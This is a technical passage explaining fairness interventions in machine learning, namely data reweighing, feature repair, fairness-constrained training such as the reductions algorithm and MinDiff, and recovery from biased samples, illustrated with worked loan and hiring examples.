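The weight w(a, y) is an importance weight of the kind used in domain adaptation, the target density divided by the source density. The source density is P(a, y) p(x | a, y). In the target, group and label are independent, but people with the same group and label have the same distribution of features as in the source, so the density is P(a) P(y) p(x | a, y). Dividing the target density by the source density cancels p(x | a, y) and leaves P(a) P(y) / P(a, y), which is w(a, y). *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff,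 Bellot and colleagues, 2024) defines a balanced distribution in the same way. Reweighing therefore prepares a model for a subpopulation shift among four subgroups: positive men, negative men, positive women and negative women.

One of Kamiran and Calders's motivating cases is about domains. Several researchers survey hospital patients, and the one covering Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. The "sensitive attribute" is the researcher, and independence means that anxiety is equally common among each researcher's patients.

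Domain adaptation and fairness differ in where the target comes from. An engineer who adapts a model to a new hospital can collect scans there and check the result. The bank has assumed a world in which sex and repayment are independent, and has no sample from it. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, point out that the problem of learning a fair and accurate classifier for a different target has no general solution without assumptions about how that target differs from the source.

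A developer can defend the independence assumption as a fact or as a moral demand. The factual claim might be that men and women repay equally often and the records are wrong, or that their repayment rates will be equal in future. Better repayment data could refute either of these, but not the moral claim that the bank should approve both groups at the same rate even if repayment differs. Oneto and Chiappa argue that deciding whether a link between group and outcome is unfair takes ethical and sociological judgement, and may not be possible from the dataset alone.

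Full independence may also be too strict a requirement. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders observe that other attributes, such as education, may explain part of a gap between groups. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that turns away people with several past accidents, and so turns away more men than women. A developer who accepts such an explanation could compute the weights separately for each level of education or number of accidents. The target would then keep the differences that these attributes explain. The developer must still judge whether those differences are fair, since unequal access to education may itself be an injustice.

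Large weights also make estimates less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average about as precisely. The 40 women in the example have an effective sample size of about 35, so the loss is small. If only 2 of them had positive labels, each of those 2 would get a weight of 7.6, so a single mislabelled woman could count as nearly eight people, and the effective sample size would drop to about 12.

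Large neural networks can often fit every training example, and once all the errors are close to zero, multiplying them by weights changes little. Schrouff and colleagues mention that reweighting increases variance and performs poorly in very large models. Some methods for spurious correlations adjust the group weights during training instead of fixing them in advance.

### Why balanced data can give unbalanced predictions

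In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran reweighing on 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 people for each of several combinations of group size and base rate. The labels were correct by construction. In the most revealing case, the minority made up 20% of the population and had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for the majority, as might happen with a disease that is more common in a small ethnic group. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

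| | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Gap in the share of positives missed | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of positives missed in the minority | 30.7% | 36.8% |

Reweighing nearly equalised the miss rates but only halved the gap in positive predictions, because the developer balanced the training data and not the people on whom the model is used. In domain-adaptation terms, the model was trained for one target and used on another. When two groups have the same error rates, their positive prediction rates still differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in their base rates. Here that is about 0.6 × 3.5, or 2.1 points, which accounts for the whole remaining gap.

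The narrower gap in miss rates was also less of a success than it looks, because about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more sick people in the minority, 82 more for every 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have noticed nothing wrong.

Ionescu and colleagues explain why the small group paid most. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing shifts each group's predicted log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by

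log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate.

The overall rate is close to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's rate shifts more. The rate of the group with the higher base rate shifted by −0.26 when that group was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority, and miss rates rose by 6.1 and 2.0 points respectively. The minority with the higher base rate was also worse off under the other five classifiers, which included a random forest and a neural network. The decision tree had almost no gap in miss rates before reweighing, which created a gap of 4.3 points against the minority.

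If faulty records understate a minority's rate of illness, by contrast, reweighing raises the predicted rate for that group towards the true one, and under some forms of bias it recovers the classifier that correct data would have produced. A developer who has only the training data cannot tell which of the two cases applies.

A feature can also keep group and label linked after the counts are balanced. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to distinguish small handwritten digits from large ones, with red or blue noise at the top of each image representing the group. When colour and label were strongly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy on images without that correlation was 38%. Training on a balanced sample raised it to 84%.

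In another version, the noise was blue if either the label or the group equalled 1, so every red image had label 0. If group and label are independent and each equals 1 half the time, two thirds of the blue images have label 1, so colour still predicts the label well. A model trained on balanced data had a worst-group accuracy of zero on images where colour depended only on the group.

Results on real photographs fell in between. In a set of celebrity portraits, about half of the people not labelled male had blond hair, compared with about 7% of the men. Balancing the sample raised a hair-colour classifier's worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below its overall accuracy of 84%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other attributes correlated with hair colour caused the remaining gap.

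Balancing can create a difference between the groups. Suppose that half of each sex in the sample of 100 people is well qualified. The 36 men with positive labels include all 30 qualified men and 6 others, while the 12 women with positive labels are all qualified. After reweighing, qualified people make up 40% of the men and 63% of the women, because the weights count women with positive labels more and men with positive labels less. If the developer then adds a penalty that makes the representation look the same for both sexes, the penalty will remove information about qualifications.

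Schrouff and colleagues found such a conflict when predicting whether readers would rate an Amazon review as helpful. On the original data, a strong enough penalty of this kind kept accuracy steady when the link between group and label changed, but on balanced data, a medium-strength penalty made accuracy less steady. They advise against balancing data by default.

### Editing the features

A developer can also change the features until they no longer reveal the group, leaving the labels and weights alone. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) introduced the disparate impact remover, which does this one feature at a time. It finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's original value with the median of these values.

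The paper illustrates this with invented test scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so the repair gives both the midpoint of their scores, 625. After the repair, both groups' scores follow the same distribution, with an average of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. The repair preserves the ranking within each sex but can change how women and men rank against each other. A woman who scored 600 now gets 512.5, below the 625 given to the man who scored 500. The repair makes sense if equal ranks within a group mean equal merit, which is again a claim about the world.

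Partial repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. With λ = 0.5, the man's 500 becomes 562.5 and the woman's 750 becomes 687.5. Full repair reduced accuracy by very different amounts across datasets. On Adult, the average of the accuracy among positives and among negatives fell from about 74% to 72%. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, with age as the sensitive attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

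The remover handles only features with a natural order, and it doesn't remove dependence between the group and combinations of features. Suppose income and savings are each high for half of the people in both groups. In group 1 they are always both high or both low, while in group 2 one is always high and the other low. Neither feature predicts the group by itself, so the remover changes nothing. Together they identify the group perfectly, and a bank that requires both to be high approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 2.

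del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, express the problem as a distance. Let d be the total variation distance between the groups' joint feature distributions, meaning the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. The best possible guess of the group from the features then has an error rate, averaged over the two groups, of

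½ (1 − d).

In the example, d is 0 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair, so the error falls from 50% to zero. The approval rates of any classifier that uses the features can differ between groups by at most this distance. If d is 0.05 and the less favoured group's approval rate is 20%, the other group's rate is at most 25%, which just meets the four-fifths benchmark.

del Barrio and colleagues therefore move all the features at once to a common distribution, chosen so that the points travel as short a distance as possible. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, work through the features in sequence instead. They adjust each one according to its distribution given the group and the features already adjusted, which also works for yes-or-no features. On criminal records from Broward County, this made the predicted re-arrest risks nearly identical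 across races and reduced accuracy only slightly. The sequence removes joint dependence only as well as the developer can estimate those conditional distributions, which is difficult for small groups.

Fairlearn's *Preprocessing*, part of the guide to an open-source library, describes an edit that needs less computation. The method fits a linear regression of each feature on the sensitive attribute and keeps the residual, the part the regression does not explain. A setting called alpha controls how much of the correlation to remove. With two groups, full removal only equalizes their averages. In the test-score example, the standard deviations would remain 100 for women and 50 for men, so a cut-off 100 points above the common average would admit about 16% of women and 2% of men. The guide warns that non-linear relationships may remain and recommends the method mainly for linear models. Even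 with a linear model, only the groups' average scores would be equal, and the shares above a threshold could still differ.

Unlike reweighing, these feature edits require knowing each new applicant's group, because the same raw score maps to different values for men and women. This raises the legal objections to explicit treatment by group, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

A developer should also check whether a fairness method is likely to make much difference. Simson and colleagues tested seven methods, including the disparate impact remover, on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. No method was best everywhere, and many changed the measures of fairness and performance by 0.01 or less. How well the other features predicted the group was an influential factor for all seven methods. The distance d suggests one reason. If the features barely reveal the group, no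 classifier that relies on them can approve the groups at very different rates, so an edit has little disparity to remove.

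## Adding a constraint to training: the reductions algorithm

Ionescu and colleagues' simulations showed that balancing the training sample does not guarantee balanced predictions. A developer can instead target the predictions directly by writing the fairness criterion into the training problem. This is computationally difficult because most training methods improve a model in small steps that follow the slope of the error, and an approval rate has no useful slope. It stays constant while people's scores shift, then jumps when one of them crosses the threshold. Early methods therefore replaced the rate with a smoother measure.

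### Two smooth substitutes

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added a penalty to logistic regression. Their prejudice remover estimates the mutual information between prediction and group,

Σ P(ŷ, a) ln [ P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) P(a)) ],

which is zero when the two are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. For a model that approves 36 of 60 men and 12 of 40 women, it is about 0.044. Training minimises the usual loss plus η times this penalty, computed from predicted probabilities so that it changes smoothly.

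On 16,281 Adult records, ordinary logistic regression was 85.1% accurate and predicted a high income 18.9 percentage points more often for men than for women. With η = 15, the gap was 5.0 points and accuracy was 80.1%. With η = 30, the gap was 1.0 point, but accuracy fell to 76.9%, barely better than predicting a low income for everyone. An older method by Calders and Verwer reached 81.3% accuracy on the same test with almost no gap. The penalised problem is also not convex, so training can get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, has since extended the idea to groups defined by several attributes at once and to more than two outcomes.

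Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, set a limit instead of a penalty. Let d(x) be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the approved side, and let ā be the average of the group indicator a. Training minimises the loss subject to

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

The middle term is the covariance between group and distance. For a linear model, this covariance is linear in the weights, so the problem stays convex and a standard solver finds the best solution. The trained classifier does not need group membership as an input. Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem, minimising the covariance while keeping the loss within a set margin of its lowest value. They had in mind the US legal doctrine that lets an employer justify some disparity by business necessity.

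Covariance is a weak proxy because it compares average distances, while approval rates depend on how many distances are positive. Suppose four men have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four women have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance is zero, yet the classifier approves three men and one woman. If we add 2 to every distance, the classifier approves three men and four women, and the covariance is still zero.

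Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that the constraint is unaffected by such shifts. They also found that flexible models can easily satisfy it by moving a few people far from the boundary, which hardly changes the approval rates. In their test on Adult, tightening the limit did not change the gap when the model was flexible enough.

### A game between prices and classifiers

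In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) kept the constraint on the rates themselves and changed how to search for a classifier. Their algorithm reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary training problems, which any training method that accepts weighted examples can solve.

Demographic parity requires each group's approval rate to lie within ε of the overall rate. This gives two inequalities per group, one setting an upper limit on its rate and one setting a lower limit. Equalized odds and equal opportunity take the same linear form. Sufficiency and predictive parity do not, because they compare people with the same prediction, and which people those are depends on the classifier.

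The next step combines error and constraints in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ(h) − ε).

Here vₖ(h) is the signed difference that inequality k limits, and the multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 sets how heavily exceeding the limit is penalized. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players. One picks classifiers to make L small, and the other picks multipliers that sum to at most B to make L large.

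The second player uses exponentiated gradient, a rule that keeps a running total θₖ for each inequality. All totals start at zero. After each round the player adds η(vₖ − ε) to θₖ, where η is now a step size, and sets

λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).

The price of a violated constraint therefore rises round by round.

The first player answers by training a classifier on adjusted costs. Rejecting a person costs 1 if the true label is positive and 0 otherwise. Approving a person from group a costs

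1{Y = 0} + λₐ/pₐ − Σ_b λ_b,

where 1{Y = 0} is 1 for a negative label and 0 for a positive one, pₐ is the group's share of the sample, and λₐ is the multiplier on "too high" minus the multiplier on "too low". The extra terms follow from how one approval moves the rates. In a sample of n people, it raises the group's own rate by 1/(n pₐ) and the overall rate by 1/n.

### One round with numbers

The sample from the reweighing example has 60 men and 40 women, with positive labels for 36 men and 12 women. Let B = 1, η = 5 and ε = 0. In the first round all the multipliers are equal and cancel out, so the first classifier comes from ordinary training. Suppose it approves 60% of men and 30% of women, or 48% overall.

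The men's rate is 12 points above the overall rate and the women's is 18 points below. The running totals become 0.6 and −0.6 for men, and −0.9 and 0.9 for women. The formula gives net multipliers of 0.204 for men and −0.329 for women, which sum to −0.125. The penalty for approving a man therefore rises by 0.204/0.6 + 0.125 = 0.47, while the penalty for approving a woman falls by 0.70.

| | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Label for training | Weight |
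|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive men | 1 | 0.47 | positive | 0.53 |
| Negative men | 0 | 1.47 | negative | 1.47 |
| Positive women | 1 | −0.70 | positive | 1.70 |
| Negative women | 0 | 0.30 | negative | 0.30 |

Each person's training label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. The weights shift in the same direction as Kamiran and Calders's, but they depend on the last classifier's decisions, whereas reweighing uses only the counts in the sample. If the women's discount grew beyond 1, approving a woman with a negative label would cost less than rejecting her, and she would enter the next round with a positive label, much as in massaging.

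### Why the result is a mixture

Suppose the second classifier approves 40% of men and 50% of women. It has overshot equal rates, so the multipliers fall, and a later round may return the first classifier again. There may be no multiplier values for which the best single classifier approves men and women at equal rates.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore return the classifiers from all the rounds and, for each decision, use the one from a round drawn at random, with every round equally likely. If a quarter of the rounds produced the first classifier and three quarters the second, the approval rate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45% for men and 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 50% = 45% for women. The error of a mixture is also a weighted average, so the problem is linear in the mixing probabilities, which ensures that the game has an equilibrium.

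The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing strategy. For demographic parity with m groups, this takes at most 16B² ln(2m + 1)/ν² rounds. Apart from sampling error, the mixture's error is then at most 2ν above that of the best mixture that satisfies the constraints, and it exceeds the limit on any constraint by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. Raising B enforces the constraints more closely but takes more rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds the classifier that minimizes error plus constraint penalties, which practical training methods do only approximately.

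The paper's experiments trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, a study of US law students and a Dutch census. On test data, the algorithm matched or beat reweighing, massaging and Hardt and colleagues' threshold adjustment, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Threshold adjustment removed the gap but sometimes made more errors than the reductions algorithm at a similar gap. Most methods reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the relative loss was largest on the Dutch data.

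One advantage of the algorithm over threshold adjustment is that it does not need to know a new applicant's group. To keep the comparison even, Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the sensitive attribute as an input, so their experiments did not test this advantage.

### From the training data to new people

The algorithm equalises rates in the training sample, but the rates among new people will differ. Agarwal and colleagues bound the difference by a term that, for most types of model, shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If one group has a hundredth as many people as another, its term is ten times as large.

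Part of this is sampling error, as in an audit. The search adds to it by selecting classifiers that have equal rates in this particular sample, which favors those whose rates are equal by chance. In the extreme case, a network that fits every training label satisfies equalized odds on the training data, regardless of how it treats new people. Developers should therefore check the constraint on data not used in training.

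Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) saw a failure of this kind when predicting income in Virginia, as they report in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted the average loss to be similar across five categories of marital status. A network trained with a penalty met every limit on the training data, but it eventually broke the limit for divorced people on the test data.

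New people may also come from a different population. If a classifier approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. If it approved both groups at the same rate, the overall rate would not change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) therefore defines demographic parity as stability under subpopulation shift. Its method trains 30 logistic regressions on samples reweighted to different group proportions, then averages them so that the overall rate stays near a chosen level for any mix of groups.

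They trained models on Californian census data and tested them in 11 other states. With the reductions algorithm, the rate of positive predictions fell below the chosen level in states with a larger share of White residents. The new method stayed closest to that level in every state, partly because it targets that level and the reductions algorithm does not. Its rate still varied a little because people of the same race also differ between states. On the Adult dataset, the new method lost more accuracy than the other methods under demographic parity.

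### The objection to randomised decisions

A bank that uses a mixture can approve one applicant and reject another with an identical file. If, within each sex, the laxer classifier approves everyone the stricter one does, then in the worked example 40% of men are certain to get a loan and another 20% get one with probability ¼. Among women, 30% are certain to get a loan and another 20% get one with probability ¾.

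Those people have grounds to complain. The bank can give them no reason for a rejection except the draw, and they may get a different answer if they reapply. The equal rates also hold only on average over the draws. If the bank drew one classifier and used it for everybody, the gap would be either 30 points in favour of men or 10 points in favour of women.

One reply is that identical applicants get identical chances. An ordinary threshold is harsher in one respect, since it always accepts a person just above the line and rejects a nearly identical person just below it. This defence works better for scarce goods, such as places in a care programme, where some people must go without anyway, than for detaining a defendant. The bank can stop people from reapplying to get a new draw by computing the draw from a fixed identifier, so that the same person always gets the same classifier.

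Agarwal and colleagues accept that some users will want a single classifier, even if it is less accurate or modestly violates the fairness constraint. With two groups, the cost adjustments δ satisfy p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ = 0, so one number determines both. The developer can train a classifier for each of many values and keep the one with the best trade-off. On test data, this grid search came very close to the full algorithm. With four groups, however, it would have to search three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which requires too much computation.

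*AL-CoLe* (2025) objects that using a mixture in practice means storing and running several models. This matters a great deal for large neural networks, though little for a few logistic regressions.

### MinDiff, a penalty on score distributions

Google chose a penalty for its own classifiers. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, describe MinDiff, which they designed for systems such as filters for abusive comments. A positive prediction there means that the system flags a comment, so the main unfairness is flagging harmless comments from one group more often. Training minimises

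ordinary loss + λ × (distance between the groups' score distributions among examples with Y = 0).

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) uses the same penalty on examples with Y = 1, to equalise the rates at which the model misses positives.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are, for example k(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)²/l²). This equals 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is

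average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k across the groups.

If the two distributions are the same, scores are as similar across groups as within them, and the total is zero. *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022) notes that, with a kernel of this type and enough data, the total is zero only if the distributions are the same.

An earlier version of MinDiff penalised the correlation between score and group, which has the same weakness as covariance. If every harmless comment from group 0 scores 0.5, while half of those from group 1 score 0.3 and half score 0.7, both averages are 0.5 and the correlation is zero. But a threshold of 0.6 flags half of group 1's harmless comments and none of group 0's. The squared MMD, by contrast, is 1 + 0.5 − 0.04 = 1.46 with l = 0.1, the value that Prost and colleagues used, which is close to its maximum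 of 2. Matching whole distributions also equalises the rates at every threshold, so the developer can move the threshold later without making them unequal. Oneto and Chiappa criticise most fairness methods for constraining only averages and similar summaries.

Fairness researchers adopted MMD from statistics, partly by way of domain adaptation. Prost and colleagues cite deep adaptation networks, a 2015 method that trains a network to keep the MMD between its representations of source and target examples small. MinDiff compares groups of people instead of domains, and final scores instead of representations. *How Robust is Your Fairness?* (2022) mentions a 2017 fairness measure, also based on MMD, that has demographic parity and equalized odds as special cases.

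On Adult, a small neural network without MinDiff was 84.5% accurate, with a 12-point gap in false positive rates. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less than 1 point while keeping accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never reduced the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to about 65% as the gap narrowed.

Prost and colleagues also reported results from two production systems, without naming the products. The first flags undesirable items. Its false positive rate for the protected group was 5.22 times that for the majority with the correlation penalty, and 2.82 times with MMD. Performance on the main task did not get worse. The improvement is large, but even with MMD, harmless items from the protected group were nearly three times as likely to be flagged as those from the majority, and the paper gives no ratio for the system without a penalty. The second system recommends items to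 users, and was measured by how often it ranks an item the user clicked above one the user did not. The correlation penalty cut the gap between groups on this measure by 60%, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65%, for a total reduction of 86%.

*Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (Prost and Beutel, 2020) explains why Google chose a penalty. Separate thresholds for each group require knowing every user's group, which privacy policies often rule out. MinDiff needs this information only in training, and only for a small sample. Google had first tried adversarial training, but it too often made models break down. By 2020 Google had launched MinDiff in several content moderation classifiers.

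### Constraints or penalties

With MinDiff, the developer picks the penalty weight λ and then finds out what gap results. TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview* advises the product owner to make this trade-off deliberately. A constraint instead lets the developer specify the acceptable gap, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight needed to meet it.

Constraining the gap and penalising it can lead to different models. Suppose three networks have gaps of 20, 10 and 0 points and error rates of 15%, 19% and 21%. A developer who can accept a gap of up to 10 points would choose the second. But if training minimises error + λ × gap, the second network beats the first only when λ is above 0.4 and beats the third only when λ is below 0.2, so no λ selects it. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves that this can happen and adds that penalties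 take a lot of work to tune. Randomising equally between the first and third networks also gives a gap of 10 points, with an error rate of 18%, which is lower than the second network's.

In their Virginia experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues found that a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as constrained training, but its results depended heavily on λ. The constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings. They also conclude that no existing algorithm has a guarantee for constrained neural networks in general.

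Their constraint was itself a substitute, since it limited the difference between the groups' average losses. On test data from Oklahoma, with race as the sensitive attribute, the best all-round algorithm lowered an index of demographic parity, which is zero at exact parity, from 0.098 to 0.083, but its error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. The algorithm that met the loss constraint most closely scored 0.103 on the index, no better than a network with no constraint.

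When networks train under a Lagrangian, the multipliers tend to oscillate, like the overshoot in the worked example. *AL-CoLe* uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation and damps the oscillation. In its fairness experiment, the final network was about as accurate and fair as a random mixture of the networks from ordinary Lagrangian training, so randomising was unnecessary.

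*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds the constraint into the network as a final layer. This layer replaces the predictions for a batch of people with the closest set of predictions whose group averages differ by at most, say, 0.05. If two groups of equal size average 0.60 and 0.40, the layer lowers every prediction in the first by 0.075 and raises every prediction in the second by the same amount, unless a prediction would leave its permitted range. The network trains with this layer in place and can adapt to it. Accuracy was typically 2–5% higher, in relative terms, than with a projection baseline, and the advantage over Lagrangian training was larger. The limit applies to average predictions, so approval rates at a threshold can still differ. The layer also requires each person's group at prediction time, which the reductions algorithm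 does not.

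## Biased samples that a fairness constraint can correct

A fairness constraint can never lower the error on the training sample, because it only removes classifiers from the search. But it can lower the error in the population if the sample misrepresents that population. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when this happens. In its model, the biased sample is the source distribution and the true population is the target, and a bank that cares only about accuracy can gain from imposing equal opportunity.

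### The model

A bank has applicants from two groups, and the smaller group makes up a share r of the total. Each group has a best classifier, the one with the fewest errors in the population. The people it approves, here called promising, make up the same share p of each group. The best classifier is wrong about any given person with probability η, which is below one half and the same in both groups. The two groups therefore have equal base rates.

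The bank's records on the larger group are accurate. In the smaller group, each good borrower stays in the sample with probability β, perhaps because some had other options. Alternatively, every good borrower stays, but each is recorded as a defaulter with probability ν.

In the model, the best rule can differ between the groups. If one rule were best for both, the bank could learn it from the larger group alone.

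Suppose there are 3,600 applicants, with r = 1/4, p = 1/2 and η = 1/3, and only a third of the smaller group's good borrowers remain in the sample.

| | Good borrowers in the population | Good borrowers in the sample | Defaulters in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, promising | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| Larger group, others | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Smaller group, promising | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Smaller group, others | 150 | 50 | 300 |

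The sample contains 100 good borrowers and 150 defaulters among the smaller group's promising applicants. A classifier trained in the ordinary way therefore rejects all of these applicants, along with the rest of the group. In the population, it makes 450 errors on the group's 900 members, while the best classifier would make 300.

Now add equal opportunity. In the sample, the best classifier approves 900 of the larger group's 1,350 good borrowers and 100 of the smaller group's 150. Both rates are two thirds, so it satisfies the constraint. A classifier that rejects the whole smaller group has a true positive rate of zero there, so it must reject the whole larger group too. That saves 50 errors in the smaller group and adds 450 in the larger one. The net cost is 400 errors across 1,800 promising applicants, or 0.22 each, which is the quantity in Blum and Stangl's condition for recovery:

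(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) = 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22 > 0.

With r = 1/4, the condition holds for every β above zero if η is below 3/7. If η is 0.45 and β is below about 0.27, the condition fails, and the classifier trained under the constraint rejects everyone in both groups.

### Why the best classifier wins

The proof starts from the fact that good borrowers go missing from the sample at random. Each has the same chance of staying, regardless of how promising they look, so the best classifier's true positive rate is the same in the sample as in the population.

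Any other classifier with equal true positive rates might, within one group, reject some promising people and approve some of the others. With η = 1/3, two of the others include as many good borrowers, on average, as one promising person. The bank can therefore replace two of the others with one promising person, which keeps the true positive rate the same but reduces the number of defaulters it approves. It can repeat this exchange until the classifier is either only stricter or only more lenient than the best one.

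Equal opportunity then forces the classifier to be stricter or more lenient to the same degree in both groups. The number of errors changes in proportion to that degree, so the minimum lies at an extreme: the best classifier, rejecting everyone or approving everyone. In the general model, positives and negatives stay in the sample with probabilities β₊ and β₋, and a share ν of the remaining positives have the wrong label. Two conditions rule out the unwanted extremes:

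(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋) > 0,

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊) > 0.

If r is at most 1/4 and η is below 1/3, both hold however severe the bias is.

### Remedies that fail

Other remedies recover the best classifier under some of these biases only.

| | Missing positives | Mislabelled positives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | yes | yes | yes |
| Equalized odds | yes | no | no |
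| Reweighting to equal base rates | yes | yes | no |
| Demographic parity | no | yes | no |

Equalized odds still works when positives are missing from the sample, because the negatives are intact and the false positive rates are therefore unaffected. Mislabelling, however, adds good borrowers to the recorded defaulters. If a third of the smaller group's good borrowers are recorded as defaulters, the group has 600 recorded defaulters, and the best classifier approves 250 of them, or 42%. In the larger group, it approves 33% of recorded defaulters. The constraint therefore excludes the best classifier, even though it approves the same share of actual defaulters in both groups.

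Demographic parity does not recover the best classifier when positives are missing from the smaller group's sample, because that classifier approves half of the larger group but only 250 of the 600 people left in the smaller group's sample. To equalise the rates with the fewest errors, the bank also approves 50 of the other 350. The smaller group's errors in the population then rise from 300 to about 321, still far below the 450 under ordinary training.

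Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that demographic parity can recover the best classifier exactly, but they measure approval rates in the original population, before anyone is dropped from the sample. A bank could measure these rates with unlabelled target data, here the features of a representative set of applicants without their outcomes.

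Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has a similar problem with mislabelling, but this doesn't follow from their model. Mislabelling removes nobody from the sample, so the best classifier still approves half of each group, and Sharma and Deshpande's result applies directly.

Reweighting gives the smaller group's positives more weight until its base rate matches the larger group's. In the worked example, a weight of 3 exactly undoes the loss. The method fails when two biases together leave the base rate unchanged. Suppose the smaller group has 900 defaulters and 300 good borrowers, and the features separate them perfectly. Two thirds of the defaulters go missing, and half of the good borrowers are mislabelled as defaulters. The records now contain 450 defaulters and 150 good borrowers. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. With slightly more mislabelling, ordinary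 training would reject all the good borrowers, but training with an equal opportunity constraint still finds the best classifier.

### What the sample cannot reveal

The guarantee depends above all on equal base rates. The smaller group's 600 records in the first table could just as well accurately represent a population in which only 40% of promising applicants repay. The most accurate policy would then be to reject the whole group, which would misclassify 25% of its members. Equal opportunity would still produce the same classifier as before, because training uses only the sample, and that classifier would misclassify 33%. Nothing in the records distinguishes the two cases. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates by pointing to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

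Equal opportunity can exclude the best classifier when noise differs between groups, even if their base rates are equal. Suppose the best classifier approves half of each group and errs on 10% of one and 30% of the other. Both base rates are 50%, but the true positive rates are 90% and 70%, so equal opportunity excludes this classifier even when the data are perfect. Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to noise that varies from person to person, but only for cases where the best classifier already has equal true positive rates across groups.

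The good borrowers missing from the sample must also be missing at random. If strong applicants find loans elsewhere, the sample might keep a third of the promising good borrowers and all the other good borrowers. The best classifier's true positive rate in the smaller group's sample would be 100 out of 250, or 40%, compared with 67% in the larger group.

Real populations rarely split into two clear-cut types. For arbitrary distributions, Sharma and Deshpande consider a classifier that may decline to decide. With a suitable penalty for declining, it decides only about people whose chance of repaying is, say, below 30% or above 70%. If its true positive rates are equal across groups, and the same two conditions hold, training on the biased sample under equal opportunity reproduces those decisions. The guarantee does not cover people between the two thresholds.

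The guarantee is narrower for a restricted type of model, such as a linear one. The best model of that type must remain the best when the label probabilities change slightly, and positives and negatives must survive at nearly equal rates. If the model remains the best under changes of up to 0.05, positives must survive at 95% to 105% of the rate for negatives. The worked example falls outside this range because its positives survive at a third of the rate for negatives.

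All these theorems assume unlimited data. A small group may have few positives left, especially if the bias recurs. If a third survive each round, about 4 in 1,000 remain after five rounds. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), which simulates the model, adds that recovery applies only to the yes-or-no decisions. The probabilities behind them may still be wrong, so a bank could not safely use them to set interest rates.

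### When only the mix of groups changes

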